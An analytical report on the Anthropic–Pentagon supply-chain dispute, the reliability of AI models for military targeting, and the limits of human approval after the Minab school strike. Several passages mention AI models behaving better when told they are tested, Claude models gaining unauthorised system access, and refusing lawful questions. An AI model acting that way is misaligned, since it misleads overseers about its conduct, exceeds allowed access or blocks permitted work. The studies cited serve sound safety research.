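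The September decision leaves the Section 4713 exclusion in force, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and forbid its contractors to use the model in defence work. The contractor in the example must stop using Claude on the Army job but may keep using it for the hospitals. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advised contractors in October to look for indirect uses as well and to be careful about what they certify to customers. Finding indirect uses could take a lot of work if another company's tool runs on Claude and that company doesn't disclose it.

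The surviving measure is much narrower than the original ones. Anthropic had estimated that all the measures together would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and related clients, and several billion dollars in 2026. The company had an incentive to estimate high, but the government offered no evidence against its figures.

### The request for a rehearing

On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to have either the same three judges or the full court reconsider the ruling. According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor" and ignored plain evidence of retaliation. The company also argues that Hegseth bypassed the law's provisions on notice and response, and that the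 ruling conflicts with the court's own precedents on due process.

A week later, former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians urged the full court to take the case. They argued that Anthropic's position strengthens America's lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching (Foretek, 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). The officials' support suggests that people can be serious about defence without siding with the Pentagon, but neither argument has much to do with what "manipulate" means.

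On November 18, the government opposed the request for rehearing. It argued that the case raises no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026). That argument is hard to accept because the majority's definition could cover any domestic supplier that builds a limit into its technology, and many companies sell such products to the government.

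Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. However, appeals courts grant very few requests for a full-court rehearing, and the judges had not announced a decision when he wrote on November 20. If they agree to rehear the case, the exclusion will probably stay in force in the meantime, since the court refused in April to suspend it.

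## Are today's AI models too unreliable to choose and attack targets?

Amodei called frontier systems "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", but he gave no failure rates and did not say which weapons or battlefields he meant. Judge Lin later wrote that questions about autonomous weapons were not for her court to answer, so the litigation produced no finding on whether Anthropic was right about its models.

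Those details matter because reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job under stated conditions, for a stated time or number of uses. The same weapon can therefore be reliable over the open sea but dangerous in a town. The public evidence supports Amodei fairly well on language models that pick targets on land, near civilians, with nobody checking their choices. It supports him much less on missile defence, and it barely covers models that developers have adapted for military use.

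### Vehicles that look different in a war

A vision model usually does well on new pictures that resemble its training pictures and worse on pictures that don't. Public photographs of military vehicles tend to be sharp, with the vehicle in the middle. In combat, the camera may shake, and smoke, trees or camouflage netting may hide much of the vehicle.

In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) at TNO, a Dutch research institute, tested a general-purpose vision model on 289 images of vehicles from three public videos from Ukraine. The model had to sort the images into classes such as military trucks and self-propelled artillery. It was right for 81 percent of the images from the first video, 45 percent from the second and 88 percent from the third. An army that had tested the model only on the first and third videos would not have known that it would do much worse on the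 second.

A finished weapon would probably do better, because the TNO team had not trained the model on military vehicles and wanted errors to study rather than the best possible classifier. But a manufacturer can't collect training images from a future war, and the enemy will change its camouflage once it learns which features the weapon relies on. Alblas and colleagues also point out that the buyer of another company's model may know little about its training data, which makes its weaknesses hard to find. This applies to any army that buys a frontier model.

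### When most objects are harmless

Even when a classifier is accurate, about half of its alarms can be false. Suppose a drone examines 1,000 objects, 10 of which are enemy radars. Its classifier finds 95 percent of the radars and wrongly flags 1 percent of everything else. On average, it flags 9.5 radars (95 percent of 10) and 9.9 harmless objects (1 percent of 990). If the drone attacks everything it flags, 51 percent of its attacks hit harmless objects.

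The result depends heavily on how common real targets are. With the same classifier, the numbers change as follows:

| Real targets among 1,000 objects | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 9.99 | 91% |
| 10 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 51% |
| 500 | 475 | 5 | 1% |

A manufacturer could therefore report the classifier's two error rates truthfully, and a commander still couldn't tell how many strikes would be mistaken without also knowing how many non-targets are in the valley.

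A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. Suppose a second, equally accurate sensor checks all 19.4 alarms. An average of about 9 radars and 0.1 harmless objects would pass both checks, so roughly 1 percent of the remaining alarms would be false. In practice, the errors are rarely independent. A good decoy can fool both sensors, and smoke can degrade two cameras at once.

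Small error rates also add up when an army strikes quickly. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times as many as was possible before. Maven supports human decisions, so this figure doesn't show how autonomous weapons perform. But at that pace, a 1 percent error rate in choosing targets would mean about ten mistaken strikes a day.

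### Missing, false and invented information

A language model that chooses targets relies partly on reports, some of which will be incomplete or false. In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well nine models plan with such reports. They wrote 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, removed the names of countries and asked each model for a plan. Three AI judges then scored the plans from 0 to 1 for their choice of targets, allocation of forces, timing and protection of friendly troops.

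Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.84, when it received the full scenario. When the researchers deleted sentences at random, its score fell to 0.82 with a fifth of the information gone, 0.74 with two fifths gone, and 0.52 with three fifths gone. When they instead replaced two fifths of the facts with conflicting reports from apparently credible sources, the score fell to 0.48, so false information lowered it far more than the same amount of missing information.

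Part of this fall was unavoidable, since human planners would also do worse if two fifths of their facts were unreliable. No human planners took the test, so we don't know how much worse. How the models handled missing or conflicting information is more informative than their scores. When the scenario no longer mentioned terrain or civilians but still gave troop numbers, they often just compared the numbers. When two reports conflicted, they tended to follow one and ignore the other. An officer in the valley could send the drone back for another look. However, the benchmark may have discouraged that kind of caution, because none of its four scoring categories explicitly rewards asking for more information.

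An enemy would also choose its false messages more carefully than a random procedure does. A language model receives genuine and forged messages alike as text, and can tell them apart only by their content or by labels someone else has added. If the enemy knows a model reads its radio traffic, a few false messages about one radar could cause a strike on a farm.

Models can also make up information. Because they predict likely text, they can produce a plausible map reference that appears in no report. An officer can check the model's summary against the original report, but a weapon that receives only the coordinates can't. Li and colleagues did not count invented facts separately, so their results don't show how often models invent them in military planning.

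All these mistakes would be less dangerous if the model's confidence reliably dropped when it was likely to be wrong. A designer could then set the weapon to attack only when confidence reached, say, 95 percent. That works only if the system is well calibrated, meaning that about 95 of every 100 judgments it makes with 95 percent confidence are correct. A classifier trained on a set of pictures in which half showed radars may be well calibrated on similar pictures but far too confident in a valley where one object in a hundred is a radar. The models tested in WARBENCH did not become suitably cautious as their information got worse, which suggests that their confidence would be a poor safeguard.

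### Knowing the law and following it

Language models answer questions about the written law of war quite accurately. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested about twenty models on 519 multiple-choice questions drawn from US documents on the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 answered 95.4 percent correctly, and the weakest model answered 81 percent correctly.

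Many of the questions are much easier than the decisions they describe. In one, an attack will probably kill 15 civilians and bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may go ahead only if the harm is not excessive compared with the advantage and the attacker takes feasible precautions. A commander already knows this rule and needs to decide whether 15 deaths are excessive, which the question doesn't test.

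GPT-4o did much worse when it had to act. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1. In each simulation, one model played all six countries for 14 turns. Every turn, each country chose up to three actions from a list of 30, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The list included five strikes on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power plants, and five on civilian targets such as a hospital and a refugee camp.

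| Model | Simulations with at least one strike on a civilian target | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | about one in six | 0.90 | 14.77 |
| GPT-4o | about one in three | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Llama 3.1 | about two in three | 3.47 | 17.43 |

The list named the targets plainly, so the models had not mistaken a hospital for a barracks. The strikes also became more harmful over time, which a short test would have missed. Drinkall gave each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, based on a few historical attacks, and the average per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five.

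The models chose civilian targets less often than the share of simulations with a civilian strike suggests. Six countries taking three actions in each of 14 turns can take up to 252 actions in a simulation. If the models used nearly all of them, Llama 3.1 chose a civilian target in at least 1.4 percent of its actions and Gemini 2.5 in about 0.4 percent. Even the lower rate would be unacceptable for deliberate attacks on hospitals. But half of the listed actions were strikes, which Drinkall acknowledges may have made the models more likely to attack. All three models are also old now.

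In WARBENCH, Li and colleagues tested newer models in January and February 2026, and the legal results were better but far from perfect. When a legal constraint applied, Claude Opus 4.6's plans respected it 92 percent of the time, GPT-5.4 Pro's 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 85 percent. Disproportionate force made up 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites 27 percent. The models broke rules mainly when they failed to notice that one applied. Letting a model reason at length before answering raised compliance by an average of 3.8 percentage points.

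The ranking of the best models is less certain than their precise scores suggest. Two of the three judges were Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, the models with the highest scores. On 27 scenarios that human experts also judged, each of these two disagreed with the experts twice, an error rate of about 7 percent. That is close to the 8 percent of cases in which Claude reportedly broke the law. A majority vote among three judges should remove some errors, but a gap of a few points between two models still means little. It is harder to explain by judging errors the much larger gap between these models and small ones that can run on a laptop, which complied 31 to 38.5 percent of the time.

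### Different answers to the same facts

Commanders can plan around a weapon's known faults much more easily than around changes in its behaviour that have no military reason. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found that telling models they are being tested can change their behaviour in this way. He asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to act as a national leader and rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The prompt described the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost each as either high or low. Each model judged all 32 combinations ten times, then repeated the task with "You are tested for alignment with human values" added at the start of the prompt.

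Average willingness fell from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model became less willing. Without the sentence, 17 of the 20 models gave the most weight to the chance of success. With it, 12 gave the most weight to civilian casualties, mostly because they gave less weight to success and public support.

Starting a war is a political decision, so the scores don't show how a model would choose among objects in a valley. The added sentence was also unusually blunt. Still, the military facts stayed the same, and a real targeting system would receive many other pieces of text that shouldn't affect its choice. The result also casts doubt on safety tests in which the model can tell it is being tested, because it may behave better in them than in use.

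Models also refuse inconsistently. In WARBENCH, the three closed commercial models refused scenarios based on the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused equally violent scenarios from the former Soviet states. Johns and colleagues found that a few smaller models refused to answer lawful questions about when troops may fire, apparently because of words such as "engage". These refusals may be harmless in a chat window, but they could get people killed if the model controlled a weapon defending a base. The Pentagon has made a version of this complaint about Claude.

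A model may also do more than its operator authorised. An AI agent pursuing a goal over many steps may take a step that nobody expected or wanted. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Engineers can prevent some of this behaviour in a weapon with simpler software outside the model, which could disarm a drone if it leaves its assigned valley or flies for more than twenty minutes. Such software can't easily enforce an order to attack only radars, because it would first have to recognise a radar.

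### What the simulations leave out

Both military simulations are too easy in one respect, because the models read about the battlefield instead of observing it. Drinkall's models read in the list that a building was a hospital, whereas a drone would have to work this out from a blurred picture of a roof. If a vision model identified objects correctly 90 percent of the time and a language model then made a lawful choice 92 percent of the time, both steps would succeed in about 83 percent of cases, assuming their errors were unrelated.

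In other respects, the simulations understate how reliable the models could be. An army can load a list of protected sites into the weapon, restrict it to one type of target and have a lawyer review its orders before launch. The countries in Drinkall's simulation had no such controls. A developer can also train a model specifically for the work, as Anthropic did with Claude Gov, but neither study tested a military version.

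The closed models' answers to the WARBENCH scenarios may also sometimes have come from memorised accounts of real conflicts rather than from reasoning about what to do. These models refused the Arab-Israeli cases although the text named no countries, which suggests that they recognised the region, and perhaps the conflict itself. The researchers removed scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their more rigorous check worked only on open models.

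These studies are therefore more useful for identifying types of failure than for predicting how often a particular weapon would fail. A usable estimate of that rate would require trials of the complete weapon in the conditions where an army intends to use it.

### Ability and reliability

A model can become much more capable and remain unreliable. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the task lengths at which each model is expected to succeed 50 percent and 80 percent of the time.

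METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50 percent horizon at 320 minutes in January, though a correction in March lowered the estimates for recent models by up to 20 percent. Headlines usually quote this figure, but a model fails half the tasks of that length. Its 80 percent horizon is shorter, since models fail more often as tasks get longer. A model that completes half of the tasks that take a person five hours might complete four in five only when they take a person half an hour. It would still fail one task in five, which no army would accept from a weapon that chooses its own targets.

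*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of model development. It rose moderately on τ-bench, one of the paper's two sets of test tasks, but hardly at all on the other, GAIA, even among the latest models. Models that reason before they answer were generally more reliable, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy.

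These results are only indirect evidence about weapons. METR's tasks come from software engineering and research, and its *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that AI ability varies greatly between types of task. A programmer can run the code, read the error message and try again, but nobody can undo a missile strike. An enemy may also disguise its forces, and software tasks rarely involve that kind of deception.

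Task length is a particularly poor guide to how hard it is to identify a target. An experienced analyst may need only a few seconds to tell a radar from a lorry, so on METR's scale this would be one of the very short tasks that current models nearly always complete. Yet the vision model in the TNO study got more than half of the images from one video wrong. The picture quality made the task difficult, and that is unrelated to how long a person needs.

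### Would a language model guide the weapon at all?

Most of this evidence concerns language models, which are poorly suited to guiding missiles. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue that criticism of one kind of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and that people should specify which system they mean. One of their categories is "last mile targeting", in which software guides a weapon that has limited autonomy or has lost contact with its operator. A narrow vision program that does this can't invent an intelligence report or change its answer because someone mentions a test, but it can still mistake a lorry for a radar, and the problem of false alarms fully applies to it.

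This argument narrows Amodei's claim but doesn't refute it, since he wrote only about frontier systems. If the army uses a small vision program to recognise radars, it doesn't need Claude on the drone, and Anthropic's warning mostly doesn't apply.

WARBENCH gives another reason not to run language models on drones. Frontier models need a data centre, so Li and colleagues ran three small models on a gaming laptop to imitate a computer in the field. The goal was five seconds per decision, but the models took about 27 to 31. Compressing them saved memory and cut the time to between 17 and 20 seconds, but legal compliance fell to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent.

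The argument is much weaker for software at headquarters that reads reports, compares possible targets and assigns them to a hundred drones. A narrow vision program cannot do this work. A frontier model is a realistic candidate, and it could receive false reports or miss a legal constraint, as happened in the benchmarks.

### Weapons that already fire by themselves

Armed forces have long trusted some machines to fire without a person approving each shot. *Warfare* (2026), a short reference entry on autonomous weapons, lists the US Navy's Phalanx system, Israel's Iron Dome and automatic sentry guns. Iron Dome detects an incoming object by radar and uses features such as its speed and direction to decide whether to intercept it. People can supervise these systems but react far more slowly than the machines do.

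These weapons show that a machine can select targets without a frontier model's breadth of knowledge, but they work in unusually favourable conditions. Few harmless objects fly towards a warship at the speed of a missile, so the ship's situation is much like the last row of the table above, where half of the objects are real targets and only 1 percent of the alarms are false. Speed and direction are also harder to fake than a vehicle's appearance, and a ship that waits to fire may be destroyed.

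The sentry gun that *Warfare* describes is a more troubling precedent. It fires at any moving object in a set area. It can do this very reliably because it doesn't try to distinguish soldiers from civilians, so using it safely depends entirely on the commander being right that no civilians will enter the area.

The existing defences are therefore a good argument against banning every weapon that selects its own targets, and Anthropic was willing to make an exception for missile defence. But we can learn little from them about a drone that searches for radars among farm vehicles. Wood and colleagues similarly write that whether a use is permissible usually depends more on its context and limits than on the system itself.

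### How reliable are people?

Human soldiers also attack the wrong targets, so perfection is the wrong standard for a machine. *Warfare* quotes a Pentagon official, Gordon Johnson, who said in 2005 that robots are never hungry or afraid and don't forget their orders. It also cites research in which up to 45 percent of soldiers and 60 percent of Marines said they would not report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. A machine has no loyalty to comrades, and its designers can make it record everything it does.

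These advantages are in discipline and honesty, but a machine also has to recognise what it sees. In earlier tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, human analysts identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent. Maven was trained mostly on data from deserts and did worse elsewhere. The software may well have improved since, but the tests at least compared people and a machine on the same kind of work. The studies of language models include no such comparison. No officers played Drinkall's 90 conflicts, and some might also have bombed the dual-use targets.

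People and machines with the same error rate would not be equally safe. A tired analyst might mistake a type of bus for a missile launcher when colleagues on other shifts would not, but if a model makes that mistake, every drone running the same model may make it on the same day. A machine with a somewhat lower average error rate than people could therefore still cause the worst single disaster. However, once somebody finds the fault, engineers can correct it in every copy, which is much harder to do with people.

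The comparison also depends on what the person would have done instead. A careful analyst with ten minutes and a second drone is a much better alternative than an exhausted one with four seconds. In a missile attack, the realistic alternative to automatic fire may be no defence. This is why Michael's examples were stronger for drone swarms than they would have been for a search of the valley.

### How quickly the claim could become outdated

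Amodei wrote only about today's systems, and AI systems change quickly. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the study that introduced METR's measure, found that the length of tasks models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR estimated that it had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR added that the newest models were failing relatively few of its tasks, so further gains are becoming harder to measure.

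Models may be getting more reliable at military tasks too, though the evidence is weaker. The best models in WARBENCH made lawful choices far more consistently than small ones, which suggests that general ability helps a model notice legal constraints. Extra reasoning also helped. A frontier model released next year will probably make fewer of the mistakes that Li and colleagues recorded.

Some failures are less likely to disappear as models become more capable. Better reasoning can't recover a detail that smoke has hidden from the camera, and an enemy will look for new ways to deceive each new model. Several of the models in Chupilkin's experiment were among the newest of August 2026, and they too changed their judgments because of one irrelevant sentence. The slow gains reported in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* also suggest that developers need to work on reliability directly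 instead of waiting for it to improve as models become more capable.

Frequent replacement also makes a model's reliability harder to establish, because test results apply only to the version tested. A newer model that makes fewer mistakes on average may make new ones in situations the old model handled safely. Hegseth wanted new models in service within 30 days of their public release, which would leave testers very little time to find these new mistakes.

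## Does human approval of each strike solve the problem?

Most developers let the military use their models to find and rank targets, provided a person makes the decision. That person is supposed to catch the model's mistakes, which works only if they have enough time and can check a recommendation against something other than the software that produced it.

The permission is very broad. Amodei told CBS that Anthropic accepted 98 to 99 percent of the military's use cases, Fortune (2026) reported. He had no access to the prompts, so the figure must be an estimate, but it shows how few exceptions he thought there were. In the valley, Anthropic's terms would let Claude do all the staff work for the strike, from reading the reports to drafting the legal justification, and leave only the approval to the officer. None of the terms that companies have published or reporters have described specify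 what the officer must review before approving a strike, or for how long.

### How Maven turns data into targets

The Maven Smart System, through which US forces used Claude, combines more than 150 sources of data on one map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about the program, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) as "Google Earth for war". Each object appears as a white dot with coordinates, a description and a label of friend or foe. Vision programs find some of the objects in satellite images and drone video. Others come from lists of fixed sites, such as bases, that analysts have compiled over many years.

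Maven can then propose a strike on an object. It weighs the available weapons and aircraft and gives a commander options, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), an explainer from the news agency AFP. Language models later let people question the system in ordinary English.

All this saves a lot of labour. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites earlier research in which 20 people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said of the war with Iran that one person had done in two weeks, for twice as many targets, what took 50 to 100 people six months before the invasion of Iraq. He put the Iraq figure at about a thousand targets, so this person would have handled about 2,000. Working twelve hours a day without a break, they would have had about five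 minutes for each, though other people may have checked the list afterwards. Sankar, whose company sells the software, presented the saving in labour as good news.

### What Claude did in the war with Iran

US officials have confirmed on the record that AI helped with targeting in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, spoke in March of a "variety of advanced AI tools". NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'* (2026) quotes his spokesman, Captain Timothy Hawkins, as saying that such tools help soldiers make "smarter decisions faster". *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that senior officials also said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons.

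The public knows about Claude's role only from press reports, which rely largely on unnamed sources and partly disagree. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the smallest role, scanning and summarising documents. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) adds that Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. According to Futurism, New York Times sources said that Claude worked with Maven to identify "points of interest". But a source close to Anthropic told Channel 4 News that Claude, though used extensively in Iran, did not draw up lists of targets.

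These accounts could all be true, since a model can rank a list that somebody else wrote. Summarising can also influence the choice of target, even if the model doesn't propose one. For example, Claude might condense forty reports on a compound into four sentences and omit the one that mentions a school. Anthropic's terms allowed all these tasks, as do the known terms of the suppliers that replaced it.

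### The school in Minab

On February 28, the first day of the war, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from just over 150 to at least 168, most of them children.

In March, Hegseth announced a formal investigation into the school strike, led by a general from outside Central Command, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26, when O'Connor reviewed the case in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility.

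Some of the evidence is public. The school stood on land that had once been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound. Satellite images show that a wall separated the two by 2017, and that by 2018 the school had a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground. The school also had a website. In September, a UN fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that there were reasonable grounds to call the strike a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that the mission's report isn't binding.

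The explanation of how the school became a target comes mainly from unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's investigation, quoted at length in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). They described smaller failures that added up. The military's database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Central Command fed the old entry into Maven, and the site became a recommended target for the first day.

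The White House wanted an overwhelming opening attack, which left little time to finalise the list. The officials said that Maven reduced hours of preparation to several minutes, and that some staff expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Hegseth had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and nobody from the team reviewed the site.

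In March, former officials and people familiar with the campaign had told Albergotti that humans were to blame, because analysts had missed changes in the satellite images and public information about the school. Albergotti argued that AI could well have caught the mistake. The later account doesn't contradict this, since people supplied the wrong information and other people relied on software to catch the error. Expecting software to do a check nobody has asked it to do is a form of automation bias, even if the software works as its maker intended.

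Nobody outside the investigation knows whether Claude processed anything about the school. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* cites New York Times reporting that the strike did not necessarily involve the part of Maven that Claude powered. It is also unclear how long any reviewer looked at the site, or whether any reviewer compared recent images with old ones. More than 120 House Democrats asked in March whether a person had verified the target. Amnesty International USA says the Senate Armed Services Committee later voted to limit Hegseth's travel funds until he releases the investigation.

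### What Amodei's answer implies

In June 2026, Amodei told Bloomberg that he did not know what part Claude had played in the strike. He called the strike "a really terrible thing to happen" but said that using Claude in it would not have violated Anthropic's policies, because the company's principle is that "a human makes the final decision". He thought the military had followed that principle.

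The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) objects that Amodei couldn't know whether the principle was obeyed without knowing how the model was used. That is fair, but he said only that he thought it was obeyed, and in every published account, people approved the targets. A cruise missile that flies to coordinates chosen by people is not a fully autonomous weapon, so Amodei was probably right about the contract.

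But if he was right, the limit covers very little of what went wrong. Anthropic's term concerns who makes the decision, while the investigators described failures in how well people made it, so the military could have complied fully with the contract and still hit the school.

This permission fits awkwardly with Amodei's main argument for the limit, that models are too unreliable. An unreliable summary can lead to a wrong strike as easily when an officer relies on it as when a weapon does. The permission makes sense only if the officer usually notices the errors. A company can reasonably answer that the law of war makes the armed forces responsible for checking targets, and that a supplier can't supervise those checks if it can't see the prompts. But in that case, requiring human approval mostly settles who is responsible for mistakes and does little to prevent them.

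### How people respond to a machine's advice

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes two experiments framed as drone warfare. Participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, and each image had a symbol marking it as enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with them at random. They could then change their answer before deciding whether to fire a missile.

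| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 135 | 423 |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct before the robot's advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

Most participants still deferred to the robot's advice, which was effectively random, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong and they had seen a reminder that mistakes could kill children.

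The task was a memory test, as Holbrook and colleagues acknowledge, and does not resemble real target identification. Participants couldn't look at the evidence again, and on average they were only about 55 percent confident in their first answers. An analyst who has an hour and can recheck the evidence is in a much better position than they were, but a reviewer with two minutes and a machine's summary is in a position closer to theirs.

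Future officers did better in the study by Kahn and colleagues. In 2025, they asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Each cadet had ten rounds of seven or ten seconds. In most rounds, a human analyst or an AI then offered advice, which was right or wrong at random, and the cadets could change their answer. The researchers compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from among the 9,000 adults in nine countries whom Horowitz and Kahn had tested for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023).

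The cadets switched in 6.5 percent of cases and the civilians in 11.6 percent. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the answer, the civilians followed wrong advice from the AI 9 percent of the time. Cadets switched 8.5 percent of the time when the researchers told them the adviser had "undergone extensive testing" and 4.6 percent when told it was still in testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human.

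Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, but their comparison of cadets with civilians can't establish this. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right and the civilians 52 percent, which is hardly better than guessing. People who can do a task have less reason to defer to an adviser. Because the researchers assigned good and bad advice at random, the cadets gained nothing by trusting the "tested" adviser more. In service, that trust would make sense only if the tests had matched wartime conditions.

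Work outside the military also suggests that the Holbrook results are near the bad end of the range. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or absent.

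Expertise doesn't remove the problem, though. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more of these errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A more accurate Maven would propose fewer bad targets, but its users might become worse at spotting those that remained.

People can also wrongly reject a system's correct output. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that identification under extreme stress. A rule requiring human approval would not have prevented the shootdown.

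### Eight minutes a target

Suppose Maven proposes 300 targets a day, and five reviewers work eight hours each. Together they have 2,400 minutes, or 8 minutes for each target, if they never take a break and no target needs a second opinion.

The number of targets is realistic. US forces hit more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours of the campaign in Iran. After three weeks, the pace had settled at 300 to 500 a day, according to a CSIS estimate reported by Newsmax. The number of reviewers is invented because Central Command hasn't published its own figure. The table gives the minutes available for each target.

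| Targets a day | 5 reviewers | 19 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 8 | 30 |
| 500 | 4.8 | 18 |
| 1,000 | 2.4 | 9 |

In eight minutes, a trained person can read a summary, look at a recent image and confirm that the coordinates match. That leaves little time to open the original reports, search online for a building's name or ask a colleague about a new wall.

Reviewers don't have to spend the same time on every target. If 270 of the 300 targets are straightforward and take four minutes each, the other 30 can have 44 minutes each. But someone first has to know which 30 are doubtful. The Minab site had a clear military label in the database, so it would probably have been given four minutes.

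More staff would help. Nineteen reviewers could spend half an hour on each of 300 targets, and that is about how many people remained in the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams after Hegseth cut them by roughly 90 percent. A shortage of reviewers is mostly a choice, because 19 reviewers are a small expense for a force that can strike hundreds of targets a day.

### Ways to make the review count

The simplest proposal is a minimum time for each decision, but this is weak by itself because an officer can wait out the time and then approve. A better option, suggested by Holbrook and colleagues, is to make people think before they see the machine's advice, or to show the advice only on request. A similar method reduced overtrust in an experiment on planning healthy meals. Nobody has shown that it works for targets, but an officer who has already written "probably a lorry" will at least notice when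 the software identifies the object as a radar.

Independent evidence would probably have helped more in Minab than a second reviewer using the same database, who would have seen the same outdated label. Reviewers need a recent image or a public source that did not pass through the targeting system. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that the most effective designs encourage people to verify a machine's output independently. Civilian-harm teams used to do some of this checking by mapping the civilian surroundings of a target, but it is unclear whether they would have caught the mistake in Minab.

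A military could also require reviewers to record their reasons, including the date of the latest image and the evidence that the site is still in military use. Someone who has to write down that the evidence is ten years old may look again. At one minute per target, this would take 300 of the 2,400 minutes in the example. The record loses this benefit if a language model writes it. If Claude did draft legal justifications for strikes, as Military Times reports, a full set of documents may not be evidence that anyone thought about the target.

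The fourth proposal is to limit the number of targets. With five reviewers and a standard of 30 minutes per target, a headquarters could approve 80 a day and would have to add staff before it could approve more. Commanders would dislike this rule most, but it is the only one that prevents a faster machine from reducing the time spent reviewing each target. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Foreign Policy In Focus, 2026) calls for a mandatory pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. These measures would take effect only after people had died, but they could prevent a second strike based on the same fault.

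### Is speed worth it?

The military mainly replies that people also die when decisions are slow. If a missile launcher fires and drives off within ten minutes, it will escape during a half-hour review. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, says that an army that cuts the process from hours to seconds makes its enemy obsolete.

This is a good argument for a quick procedure for moving targets, but it does little to excuse a hurried check of a building. Central Command needed many strikes at once to paralyse Iran's forces before they could respond, but nobody had to leave verifying the targets to the last moment. According to Albergotti, the Minab compound was probably on a list that the military had kept for decades, so analysts could have rechecked it in any quiet month before the war.

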